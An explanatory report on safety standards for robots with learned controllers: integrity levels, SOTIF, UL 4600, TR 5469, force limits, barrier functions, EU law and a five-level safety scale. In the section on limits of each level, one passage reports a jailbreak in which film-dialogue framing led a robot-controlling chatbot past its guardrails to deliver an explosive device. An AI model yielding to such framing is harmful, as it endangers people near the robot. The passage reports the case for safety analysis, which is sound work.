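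Lundteigen explains that SILs exist partly because the failure rate leaves out some types of failure and gives no guidance on how to design software or which procedures to follow. A higher SIL brings stricter rules for all of these, so a stop with an excellent calculated failure rate but carelessly written software does not reach SIL 3. *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, published in the trade magazine Electronic Design, overlooks these rules when it calls SILs one-dimensional on the grounds that they involve only the probability of failure.

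We don't know very precisely how much the development rules help, because nobody can count the bugs that a review prevented. More precise failure rates won't settle this. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report, offers such rates using Markov models, which describe how a system moves between working and failed states, but a mistake in the specification would be just as hard to see in them.

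### A protective stop for the robot's arm

Suppose the warehouse robot's arm can swing a carton at 2 metres per second and hit a worker on the head. The maker decides on a protective stop, in which a laser scanner detects anyone who comes too close and a separate safety circuit brakes the arm. If no product standard sets the safety level for this stop, the maker can find it with the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a decision tree with three choices.

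Severity is S1 if the injury would normally heal, and S2 if it would normally be permanent or fatal. Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise it is F1. Avoidance is P1 if a person could get out of the way under specific conditions, and P2 if she hardly could. Each combination leads to a required performance level, written PLr:

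| Severity and exposure | P1: avoidable under some conditions | P2: hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | PLr a | PLr b |
| S1, F2 | PLr b | PLr c |
| S2, F1 | PLr c | PLr d |
| S2, F2 | PLr d | PLr e |

A blow to the head can kill, so severity is S2. People work a metre or two away for the whole shift, so exposure is F2. The arm covers a metre in half a second, and the worker may be looking at her own shelf, so avoidance is P2. With these three ratings, the stop needs PL e. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition justifies P2 if the hazard develops too fast, if people lack space to escape, or if they cannot easily notice the hazard. Any one of these is enough, but untrained users and complicated operation count only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

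PL e is expensive, so the maker may try to reduce the requirement to PL d by slowing the arm enough that a worker has time to step aside, which would change P2 to P1. But Hauke and colleagues say the designer cannot rely on ordinary control components for this, because they could fail. In their example, a pair of rollers normally turns towards the operator's hand and so cannot draw it in, but a control fault could reverse them. The slower speed therefore counts if the arm's gearbox physically cannot turn faster, and can count if a separate safety function limits it, but not if the limit is inside the learned controller.

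The maker could also argue that a dangerous swing is unlikely in the first place. The standard then allows it to lower the required level by one step, but since 2023 the maker has had to justify and document this. Hauke and colleagues don't accept a low number of accidents as a justification for paper-cutting guillotines, because these machines already have PL e safety functions, which may be why accidents are rare. For the same reason, the maker cannot use its two years without a serious injury to justify PL d if the robots in the warehouse already have a PL e stop.

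The engineer still has to decide at what distance the scanner triggers the stop. Suppose the scanner, the circuit and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds. In the worst case the arm moves towards the worker at 2 metres per second while she walks towards it at 1.6, so the gap shrinks by

$$(2 + 1.6) \times 0.3 \approx 1.1 \text{ metres}.$$

The scanner has to react when she is more than 1.1 metres away. An engineer who forgot to include her walking speed would calculate 0.6 metres. The arm would then hit her even if every component worked perfectly and the calculated failure rate was well inside the PL e band. That rate does not reflect mistakes in the specification, but the standard also requires a review of the specification and a validation of the finished function, either of which may catch the mistake.

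A correct PL e stop means if the scanner detects a person within the set distance, the arm will almost certainly brake in time. The level doesn't cover a carton that slips from the gripper, a wheel that rolls over a foot, or a battery fire. Each of these needs its own protective measure. The standard also doesn't cover hacking, although DGUV notes that IT security can affect safety functions.

The stop is especially useful for robots with learned controllers because it doesn't depend on the controller being right. The scanner and safety circuit can brake the arm whatever the trained model commands. This advantage disappears if a trained model also does the detecting, and the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for AI software.

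In the kitchen, the three choices are the same, so the required level is still PL e, but the function may need to be quite different. A scanner that looks for adult legs at knee height can miss a crawling toddler. Hauke and colleagues' checklist for adequate risk reduction includes whether the designer has considered the consequences of other people using a machine made for professionals. The maker could put "PL e" on the box of both versions, but the label would be misleading on the family version.

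### How cars get an ASIL

ISO 26262 rates hazardous events, which combine a hazard with a driving situation. In an example from the consultancy Kugler Maag, a car's lights go out on a winding road in the dark. The same fault would hardly matter in a car park at noon.

The analyst rates each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how often the driving situation occurs, not how often the lights fail. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and rates what the driver can do, not what the car's electronics can do.

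A table in the standard combines the three ratings into a level. If none of them is zero, adding the digits gives the same result. A sum of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is ASIL B, 9 is ASIL C and 10 is ASIL D, the strictest level. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. An analyst who rates the lighting failure S3, E3 and C3 gets ASIL C. A colleague who thinks most drivers could still brake safely would choose C2 and get ASIL B. Both ratings are defensible, so carmakers have to document their reasons.

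This derivation doesn't use the probability that the lights fail. The analyst assumes the fault and rates how bad it would be, and the resulting ASIL determines how rigorously the carmaker has to prevent it. ISO 26262 does suggest target rates for random hardware failures, which are below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for both C and B, with no target for A. Because B and C share a target, meeting it isn't enough to show ASIL C, which also requires stricter development and testing than ASIL B.

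Controllability also connects ASILs to the SAE levels. Suppose a car's steering pulls briefly to one side, and the analyst chooses C2 because an attentive driver could usually correct it. If the same steering is used in an SAE Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel, the rating becomes C3 and the ASIL goes up by one, because there is no driver to correct the fault. A robot that loses its supervisor can need a more dependable safety function for the same reason.

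### One function, one hazard

An integrity level applies to one safety function against one hazard, not to a whole robot. Lundteigen writes that safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to specific functions, not to the system that carries them out. Manufacturers sell components with SIL certificates, which helps people who build safety functions from them, but installing a certified scanner doesn't give the robot a SIL.

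The warehouse robot could have a PL e stop for its arm, a PL c speed limit for its wheels, and no safety function for hot pans. Averaging these would make no sense. Taking the lowest level, which works reasonably well for CMMI, would be better but still not enough, because a hazard that nobody thought of has no safety function and so no level to include.

The arm needs PL e because it is fast, heavy and close to people, whereas a soft, slow toy robot may need no safety function. A high required level is therefore not a sign of quality, just as crossing a capability threshold is not a sign of quality in an AI model.

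Functional safety also requires someone to specify the correct behaviour in advance. This is easy for the protective stop, because a technician can test "brake the arm within 0.3 seconds when a person is closer than 1.1 metres" with a dummy and a stopwatch. It is much harder for "carry the soup past the child carefully", which has no agreed trigger, reaction or time limit. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of embodied AI safety, treats functional safety as the earliest of three approaches, followed by physical safety, which limits the force and pressure of contact with people, and then behavioural safety, which concerns what the robot decides to do.

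Even stopping is not always safe. If the kitchen robot freezes while lifting a grandmother out of her chair, it leaves her hanging halfway up, and if it lets go, she falls. An engineer has to specify the right action at each point in the lift before anyone can calculate how often the robot fails to take it.

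## What do existing safety standards require when the controller is learned?

SILs and PLs grade how dependably a safety function works, but the warehouse robot can hurt someone even when every component works. Suppose a worker in a brown jacket crouches among the cartons, and the learned controller mistakes her for a carton and grabs her. The cameras deliver sharp images, the software runs without an error, and the motors go where the controller sends them. The robot can also misread an instruction. Feng and colleagues point out that an order with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement.

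### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have a standard for such cases, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF. It recognises that a car can be unsafe even when it does what its designers intended, whereas ISO 26262, the source of the ASILs, assumes that such a car is safe. The designers may have forgotten a situation, or the car may not be good enough at what they specified, for example because it cannot recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain. ISO considers these weaknesses particularly relevant to machine learning.

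A weakness causes harm only in certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. Low sun could be one. Another is misuse that the maker should have foreseen, such as a driver who stops watching the road while an SAE Level 2 feature is steering. Deliberate tampering is out of scope, and the draft ISO put to a vote, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a fake hand used to fool the steering wheel sensor.

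The engineer then sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. For the warehouse robot, the four areas might look like this:

| | Robot behaves safely | Robot behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A standing worker in a yellow vest | A crouching worker in a brown jacket, found in testing |
| Unknown | An untested situation that would turn out fine | A situation nobody has thought of |

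For a known dangerous scenario, the maker can improve the system, restrict where it operates, or hand control to a person. The maker then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must first find unknown dangerous scenarios through long test drives, simulation, and reports from vehicles already on the road. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing industry body ASAM, states that the maker must prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

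A redundant, identical camera helps if the first one breaks, but the software company itemis explains in its glossary that it does not help against a performance limit, because it has the same weakness. If the first camera cannot distinguish the brown jacket from cardboard, the second cannot either. A laser scanner might be able to, because it measures distance.

ISO 21448 leaves the maker to set and justify an acceptable level of risk. The 2021 draft suggests deriving a figure from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, or comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of wind, which drivers can already handle. The first method is harder for robot makers because nobody has comparable statistics for household tasks, such as how often a person carrying soup through a kitchen scalds a child.

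ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a committee draft, applies the same idea to machines such as excavators. ISO is also revising ISO 21448, and the revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### What UL 4600 requires of a safety case

ISO 21448 describes how to look for dangerous scenarios, while UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, specifies what the whole safety argument must cover. UL 4600 is meant for products that do not rely on a human driver or operator as their main protection, and it was written mainly with self-driving cars in mind.

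UL 4600 requires the maker to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, including the operating domain, sensors, training data, maintenance, software updates, and people who come near the machine without choosing to. If a topic does not apply, the maker has to explain why. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The standard does not prescribe a particular test or a maximum accident rate.

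The maker must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the argument still holds in use. The warehouse robot's safety case might include the claim that the arm seldom needs its protective stop because workers walk around the robot. If the stops rise from five a shift to fifty, that part of the argument has failed, even if nobody has been seriously hurt in two years.

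Monitoring matters more for learned components because a robot can be in the conditions it was designed for and still face something its model never learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a system that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Checking the car's location would catch only the first problem. For the others, the car needs software that recognises unfamiliar images, and that software can also miss some of them.

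The flexibility of UL 4600 suits new technology, since nobody could have written a complete list of tests for warehouse robots ten years ago. It also means that two makers can conform with evidence of very different strength, so a lot depends on the assessor. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600. In his later talk *Embodied AI Safety*, about his book of the same name, he goes further than the standard and argues that safety engineers should satisfy several constraints at once instead of minimising one overall risk. On that view, a low average injury rate could not make up for a robot regularly overlooking toddlers.

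### Standards for the learned component

UL 4600 applies to a whole product. The most detailed general guidance for the learned component inside it is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report assigns each use of AI a usage level based on how much safety depends on that use. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the warehouse robot.

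| TR 5469 usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A trained model detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Is part of a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A trained model checks the scanner for dirt |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A trained model helps engineers design the stop |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller influences how often the stop has to act |
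| D | Is outside it and cannot affect it | A stock-counting model runs on a separate computer |

These levels describe how the robot is built, not how good its model is. The same trained model could be at level C in one robot and level A1 in another.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods. A neural network can span several classes, because the ordinary code that runs it may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III. The report offers no acceptable way to use Class III technology at levels A to C. At those levels, even Class I and II systems must finish learning before they go into use. A system may keep learning during use only at level D.

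TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. TR 5469 is itself a technical report, which contains guidance, so a maker cannot be certified against it. ISO and IEC are now turning it into a specification, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements and whose third will contain examples. Consultation on the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. Until the series is finished, a maker that wants a trained model to trigger the robot's protective stop has little to certify the model against.

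Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 to extend ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Engineers start with a safety requirement for the car and work out what the learned component must contribute. If the car has to stop for pedestrians in the rain, the training and test data must contain enough pedestrians in the rain, including people with umbrellas and people in wheelchairs. The engineers then have to argue that the data, training and tests together meet the requirement, and plan how to monitor the component after release. The document sets no universal error rate. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional format that ISO has to review within three years.

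### An independent safety channel

Because a learned controller is hard to certify, engineers usually put an independent safety channel around it, like the warehouse robot's protective stop. This channel can limit speed, force or working space, and engineers can give it a PL or SIL without understanding the controller. The robot's scanner measures distance and does not classify objects, so it stops the arm for the worker in the brown jacket just as it would for a carton in the same place.

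TR 5469 describes two main versions. In one, a monitor detects danger and either switches to a simple backup controller or cuts the power. In the other, often called a safety cage, the controller keeps running, but conventional software holds its commands within fixed limits.

The channel also makes updates easier, because the maker can retrain the controller every month without retesting the scanner and brakes. But the maker does have to check how often each new version triggers them. A controller that takes tighter turns around people could trigger the stop ten times as often, which would wear out the stop's switches sooner. Because the controller can affect the channel in this way, it is at TR 5469 level C and not D.

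When the robot and the worker have to touch, the channel has to limit force. The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. Its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers complete robot installations from commissioning to decommissioning and now includes contact limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. That specification sets maximum forces and pressures for each part of the body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons if the robot presses or clamps, and twice that for a brief impact. The specification doesn't allow a higher limit for brief impacts to the head.

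ISO/TS 15066 estimates the force of an impact by treating the body as a spring:

$$F = v\sqrt{\frac{k}{1/m_H + 1/m_R}}$$

Here v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and of the robot's moving parts. For the chest, the specification uses 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kilograms. If the robot's arm and carton have an effective mass of 10 kilograms and move at 2 metres per second, the force is about 890 newtons, more than three times the limit. The arm would have to slow to about 0.6 metres per second to meet the limit. A carton's sharp corner could exceed the pressure limit at an even lower speed, and the arm would still have to avoid people's heads.

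The pressure limits come from pain measurements on adult volunteers, so they are a poor guide to what a toddler can tolerate.

TR 5469 warns that a simple limiter can restrict a learned component so much that the system just behaves like the limiter. A warehouse robot with a capable learned controller would then move slowly and stop whenever someone walked past.

### Where the channel fails

A heavy robot cannot stop at once, so the channel has to act while the robot can still reach a safe state. A robot that rolls at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. On wet kitchen tiles, where it might brake at only 0.3 metres per second squared, it needs 3.75 metres. A channel designed for a dry warehouse floor would brake far too late there, even if all its parts worked. TR 5469 recommends methods from control theory, such as control barrier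 functions, that take the robot's dynamics into account.

Legged robots are harder to make safe because cutting the power, the simplest safe response for a fixed arm, could be the most dangerous thing to do to a humanoid. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. If a 70-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules. The warehouse robot's 10-kilogram arm and carton, moving at 2 metres per second, have 20 joules of kinetic energy.

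A humanoid can instead sit down or crouch, but only if its balance software keeps working. If that software is a learned controller, the safety function depends on the component it was supposed to be independent of. The maker could train and test a separate controller for sitting down, which is a much narrower task than general work. Or it could keep people farther away than the robot can fall, but then the humanoid could not work beside anyone.

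No published ISO standard deals properly with this case. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply in factories. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier on the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, so publication before 2028 is unlikely. Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes.

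A safety channel also cannot stop a harmful act that breaks no physical limit. The kitchen robot could set a pan of boiling water at the edge of the table, where a toddler can reach it, or pour drain cleaner into an empty lemonade bottle, all while moving slowly, pressing gently and staying in its permitted space. The maker can add safeguards, such as a temperature sensor that stops the gripper from lifting hot pans, but that sensor would also prevent the robot from cooking pasta. Engineers cannot foresee every such act and build a sensor for it. For these hazards, the maker needs evidence about what the learned controller itself will do.

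### Standards for the warehouse and the kitchen

The warehouse robot is stable on its wheels, so ISO 25785-1 will not cover it. ISO 10218 applies to its arms, and ISO 26058-1, a working draft for industrial mobile robots, may eventually apply to the rest.

The relevant standard for a robot in a kitchen is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, set requirements based on the conditions of physical contact with people, and include more on functional safety. The maker therefore cannot assume that its ISO 10218 assessment still applies once it sells the same hardware to families.

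| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without faults in road vehicles | Published 2022; under revision |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024; provisional format |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published 2024; guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements based on TR 5469 | In development |
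| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installations | New editions published 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, then service robots | 2014 edition; final draft of the next in approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in June 2026 |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will apply to most machines from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can often assess their own machines under the regulation, but a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensures a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body has to assess only the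 system, not the whole machine.

The Regulation also has design rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Movement space is easy to define for the warehouse robot, but the task is much harder to define for a kitchen robot that accepts any spoken request.

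The machine-learning rule requires a notified body to assess the robot only if a learned component ensures a safety function. The rule does not apply if a conventional scanner and circuit stop the arm, but it probably does if a trained model detects the people. Makers therefore have a financial reason to build a safety channel that is independent of the learned controller, which is mostly good. However, a learned controller that can pour drain cleaner into a lemonade bottle also avoids outside assessment, as long as its maker does not rely on it for a safety function.

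The Regulation's scope is uncertain in two ways. It does not define "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a model it trained once and then froze does not evolve. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, and the kitchen robot's maker might claim that exclusion.

When the Regulation takes effect in January, notified bodies will probably have to assess learned safety functions before TS 22440 is finished. They will have guidance from TR 5469 and examples from the car industry, but no settled international requirements for deciding whether a trained model detects people reliably enough.

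## Can robots be graded by how their safe behaviour is produced?

A safety channel cannot stop the kitchen robot from pouring drain cleaner into an empty lemonade bottle, so another mechanism has to. The robot could refuse the request, a parent could notice and say "stop", or the robot could predict that a child might drink from the bottle. Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have ranked mechanisms like these on a five-level scale, L1 to L5, which grades how a system's safe behaviour comes about.

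*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Embodied AI*, by Tan, Liu and colleagues from the laboratory, East China Normal University and Tsinghua University, applies the scale to robots. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the same laboratory, defines the levels for AI in general. It describes L1 and L2 as resistance, the ability to withstand known threats. L3 to L5 add resilience, the ability to recover from and adapt to unforeseen events.

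| Level | What produces the safe behaviour | A case in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai L1, alignment | Training that makes the model refuse harmful instructions | The robot refuses to mix bleach with drain cleaner |
| Shanghai L2, intervention | A person or monitor that halts or redirects the system | A parent says "stop" and the arm stops |
| Shanghai L3, mimetic reflection | Imitation of proven safe behaviour, which the system uses to anticipate risks | The robot turns a pan handle inwards, as the people in its training videos did |
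| Shanghai L4, evolutionary reflection | Safety mechanisms that keep adapting during use | After a near miss with a toddler, the robot trains on similar cases in simulation |
| Shanghai L5, verifiable reflection | Safety reasoning backed by mathematical proof | The robot moves a pan only after proving that its path stays out of a toddler's reach |

"Reflection" here means that the system predicts what an action would lead to and checks the prediction before it acts.

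### What limits each level

Developers usually reach Shanghai L1 by fine-tuning a model on good examples, or by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. The model learns which requests tend to go with harm. Sun and colleagues call this approach static and based on correlation, and say it needs continual updates to cope with new tasks and attacks. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one such attack. Phrasing the instructions as film dialogue got a chatbot that controlled a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails. Ordinary kitchen requests can also be dangerous without any attack. "Pour the rest of this into that empty bottle" seems harmless to a robot that doesn't know what "this" is or who might drink from the bottle.

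At Shanghai L2, a person or device monitors the system and intervenes when its behaviour crosses a threshold. Sun and colleagues say that this works only if the feedback is timely and reliable. A pan that slides off a 90-centimetre worktop reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds, which is too fast for a parent across the room to say "stop". Drivers in the takeover studies needed seconds to respond. The warehouse robot's PL e stop could halt a swinging arm in time, but it gets the same level as the parent because both are interventions. Shanghai L2 therefore covers everything from a very dependable safety function to a distracted person with a remote control.

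Imitation has a fairly obvious limit that the definition of Shanghai L3 does not include: the robot has the fewest examples of the situations in which it most needs help. People who are good at carrying pans seldom let one tip, so recordings of them rarely show what to do once a pan has started tipping.

Reflection can also repeat the mistake it was meant to catch. If the learned controller mistakes the worker in the brown jacket for a carton, and the robot uses the same camera images and trained model to predict the result of grabbing her, it will predict a successfully picked carton. An engineer would call this a common-cause failure. Reflection helps much more when the robot sees the scene correctly but has chosen a bad plan.

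Prediction also takes time, and a robot rolling at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during each second it spends predicting. Sun and colleagues propose pairing a slow model, which analyses new or complicated risks, with a fast one that reacts immediately. Over time, training would transfer what the slow model has learned to the fast one. This is a sensible design for risks the system has met before, but the robot would still have to wait for the slow model to analyse unfamiliar ones.

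### Robots that change their own safety mechanisms

Sun and colleagues compare Shanghai L4 to an immune system, which gets better at fighting infections through exposure to them. In their design, an attacker looks for the system's weaknesses in a simulated "safety wind tunnel", a verifier extracts lessons from what the attacker finds, and the system retrains. They admit that the comparison has an important limit, because living things can survive many individual failures, whereas an advanced AI system might not get a second chance after a catastrophic one. A kitchen robot should not learn to prevent scalds by scalding people, so most of the learning has to happen in simulation or after near misses.

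They argue by induction that such a system would stay safe. Its developers start with a version that is verifiably inside a defined safety margin and make sure that each upgrade keeps it inside. If a new kind of danger takes the system outside the margin, it halts, and its developers set a new margin and a new verified starting point.

The induction works if every step is certain, but a small doubt at each step adds up. Suppose the maker retrains the robot every month and is 99% sure each time that the new version stays inside the margin. If the errors are independent, the chance that all sixty versions over five years do so is

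$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

At 99.9% per update, the chance is about 94%. The halt-and-reset step would limit the damage from a bad version, but only after someone or something detects the problem.

Extra testing can raise those percentages only so far. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence requires engineers to understand how the system works inside as well as test it. Each retraining makes part of that understanding out of date. An update that teaches the robot to recognise crouching workers could also make it slightly worse at recognising people on ladders, and nobody would know without retesting it on ladders. Under TR 5469, AI that can affect a safety function should for this reason finish learning before it goes into use. Moving up from Shanghai L3 to L4 can thus weaken the evidence for a robot's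 safety even if it improves the robot's behaviour.

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) proposes that developers test changes in simulation and then on the real hardware, log every change to software or body, and be able to roll back to a safe earlier configuration. High-risk changes, such as a new task objective or model structure, would need stronger verification and a person's authorisation. Authorisation is a form of human intervention, so a sensibly designed robot at Shanghai L4 would still depend on Shanghai L2.

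### The AI-45° Law

The Shanghai levels grew out of an earlier idea from the same laboratory about how fast safety should improve. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) plots an AI system's capability on one axis and its safety on the other, and recommends that developers stay close to the diagonal, so that safety rises in step with capability. Short dips below the line are tolerable, but long ones increase the risk of a catastrophe. A developer who stays far above the line may be holding back useful technology needlessly. Crossing a yellow line is a warning that capability has begun to outpace safety, and red lines mark irreversible, catastrophic risks that nobody should ever accept.

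Sun and colleagues plotted safety and capability scores for leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They found capability scores well above safety scores and concluded that safety lags far behind. That may be true, but the chart is weak evidence for it, because the 45° line marking equal scores is meaningful only if one unit of safety is equivalent to one unit of capability. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for capability and 0.6 for safety. If the testers used harder capability questions, the same model might score 0.6 on both and land on the line without being any safer.

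The problem is worse for robots. If the kitchen robot completed 99% of its tasks and hurt nobody in 99% of them, it would be exactly on the diagonal, but at fifty tasks a day it would injure someone every other day on average.

The law is more convincing as a rule of thumb. A maker who gives the warehouse robot a longer and faster arm should also strengthen its protection. The risk graph in ISO 13849 already works this way, because it requires a higher performance level for a blow that could kill than for one that would bruise. But the graph rates each hazard rather than the robot's general ability, so a robot that learns to fold napkins becomes more capable without needing new protection.

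### The causal ladder

Yang and colleagues also proposed a "causal ladder" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They took the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder ranks questions about cause and effect. The lowest rung covers questions about what occurs together, such as whether burns are more common in homes where pans stand near the edge of the stove. The middle rung covers questions about what would happen if someone moved the pans. The top rung covers questions about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a burned child would have escaped injury if the pan's handle had pointed inwards.

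The laboratory's ladder has three layers: approximate alignment (Shanghai L1), an "intervenable" layer (L2) and a "reflectable" layer, which is divided into L3 to L5.

Pearl's ordering has a mathematical basis, since data about what goes together generally can't be used to work out what a change would do. The ordering does not carry over to the Shanghai levels, partly because they use "intervention" differently. Pearl uses the word for a kind of question that a reasoner can answer, while at Shanghai L2 it means something that a person or monitor does to the robot. A light beam that cuts the power to a press intervenes reliably in the Shanghai sense, but it can't predict what a change would do.

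The 2024 paper has a second list of five, the levels of trustworthy AGI: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. These are the functions that people would have to be able to trust. The kitchen robot would need to see the toddler, infer that she can reach the pan, choose a safer place for it, keep doing so when unsupervised, and coordinate with a parent who is also moving pans. These levels do not correspond to those on the Shanghai scale, where Level 3 is about learning by imitation rather than trustworthy decisions.

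### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Shanghai L5 requires proof, and engineers can already prove some safety properties of robots. One of their tools is the control barrier function, which Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* compares to an invisible wall. The function represents safety as a number, h, which the robot has to keep at or above zero. A small program checks every command from the learned controller and changes only those that would let h fall too fast.

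Suppose the warehouse robot rolls straight towards a worker who is standing still. Call the distance to her d, the robot's speed v, and the strongest braking the floor allows a. The robot needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so a natural choice for h is the distance left over:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

As long as h is at least zero, the robot can still stop in time. All the combinations of distance and speed for which this is true make up the safe set. To keep the robot inside it, the program requires that

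$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large and only slowly when it is small. At zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts with a positive margin therefore never uses it up.

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at whatever acceleration u the controller commands. Putting these into the condition gives an upper limit on the command:

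$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With braking of 1 metre per second squared, γ equal to 1 per second, and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the worker | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.875 m | +0.25 m/s² (may speed up gently) |
| 2 m | 0.875 m | −0.42 m/s² (must brake moderately) |
| 1.125 m | 0 m | −1 m/s² (must brake fully) |

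If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 at a distance of 3 metres, the program reduces it to 0.25. If the controller commands the robot to slow down, the program does nothing. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the robot always has a permitted command. Together these facts prove that the robot will not roll into the worker, whatever the controller commands.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and several of them fail in a kitchen. On wet tiles the robot brakes at only 0.3 metres per second squared, so if someone steps out 1.125 metres ahead, it hits her at about 1.25 metres per second. The equations also assume that she stands still. Even on a dry floor, if she walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while it brakes for a second and a half, they must start about 3.5 metres apart for it to have stopped by the time they meet. A delay of 0.3 seconds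 before the brakes act adds another 0.9 metres, because both keep moving.

Engineers can deal with all of this by assuming the worst. If they design for wet tiles and limit the kitchen robot to 0.3 metres per second, it can stop within 15 centimetres. The robot will be annoyingly slow, but an assessor can easily check the braking assumption by wetting the tiles and measuring the stopping distance.

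Sensing is harder because the robot has to measure d. If a trained model fails to detect the toddler, the program calculates a comfortable margin to the wall behind her. The proof about the brakes is still correct, but it doesn't cover how often the model will miss her. The maker needs evidence from tests and use to establish that frequency.

The designer must also be able to write the hazard as a formula. A forum post, *open questions in physical ai safety*, separates "action safety", such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from "decision safety", which concerns whether an action was right in context. According to the post, existing methods handle the first well, but almost nothing currently guards the second. Its example of a bad decision is a robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove. An engineer could write a barrier function for that mistake, based on the distance between anything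 flammable and a hot surface. Nobody has a formula for "do not leave things where someone might misunderstand them", which is the rule broken in the lemonade bottle example.

### Is a reflecting robot safer than one with a reliable stop?

The braking program is hard to place on the Shanghai scale. It overrides the controller when a threshold is close, so its mechanism is an intervention, or L2. It also comes with a mathematical proof, which is the mark of L5, although it does not reflect on anything. On a scale that ranks mechanisms, adding a proof should not move a robot up three levels, but ignoring the proof would also be odd.

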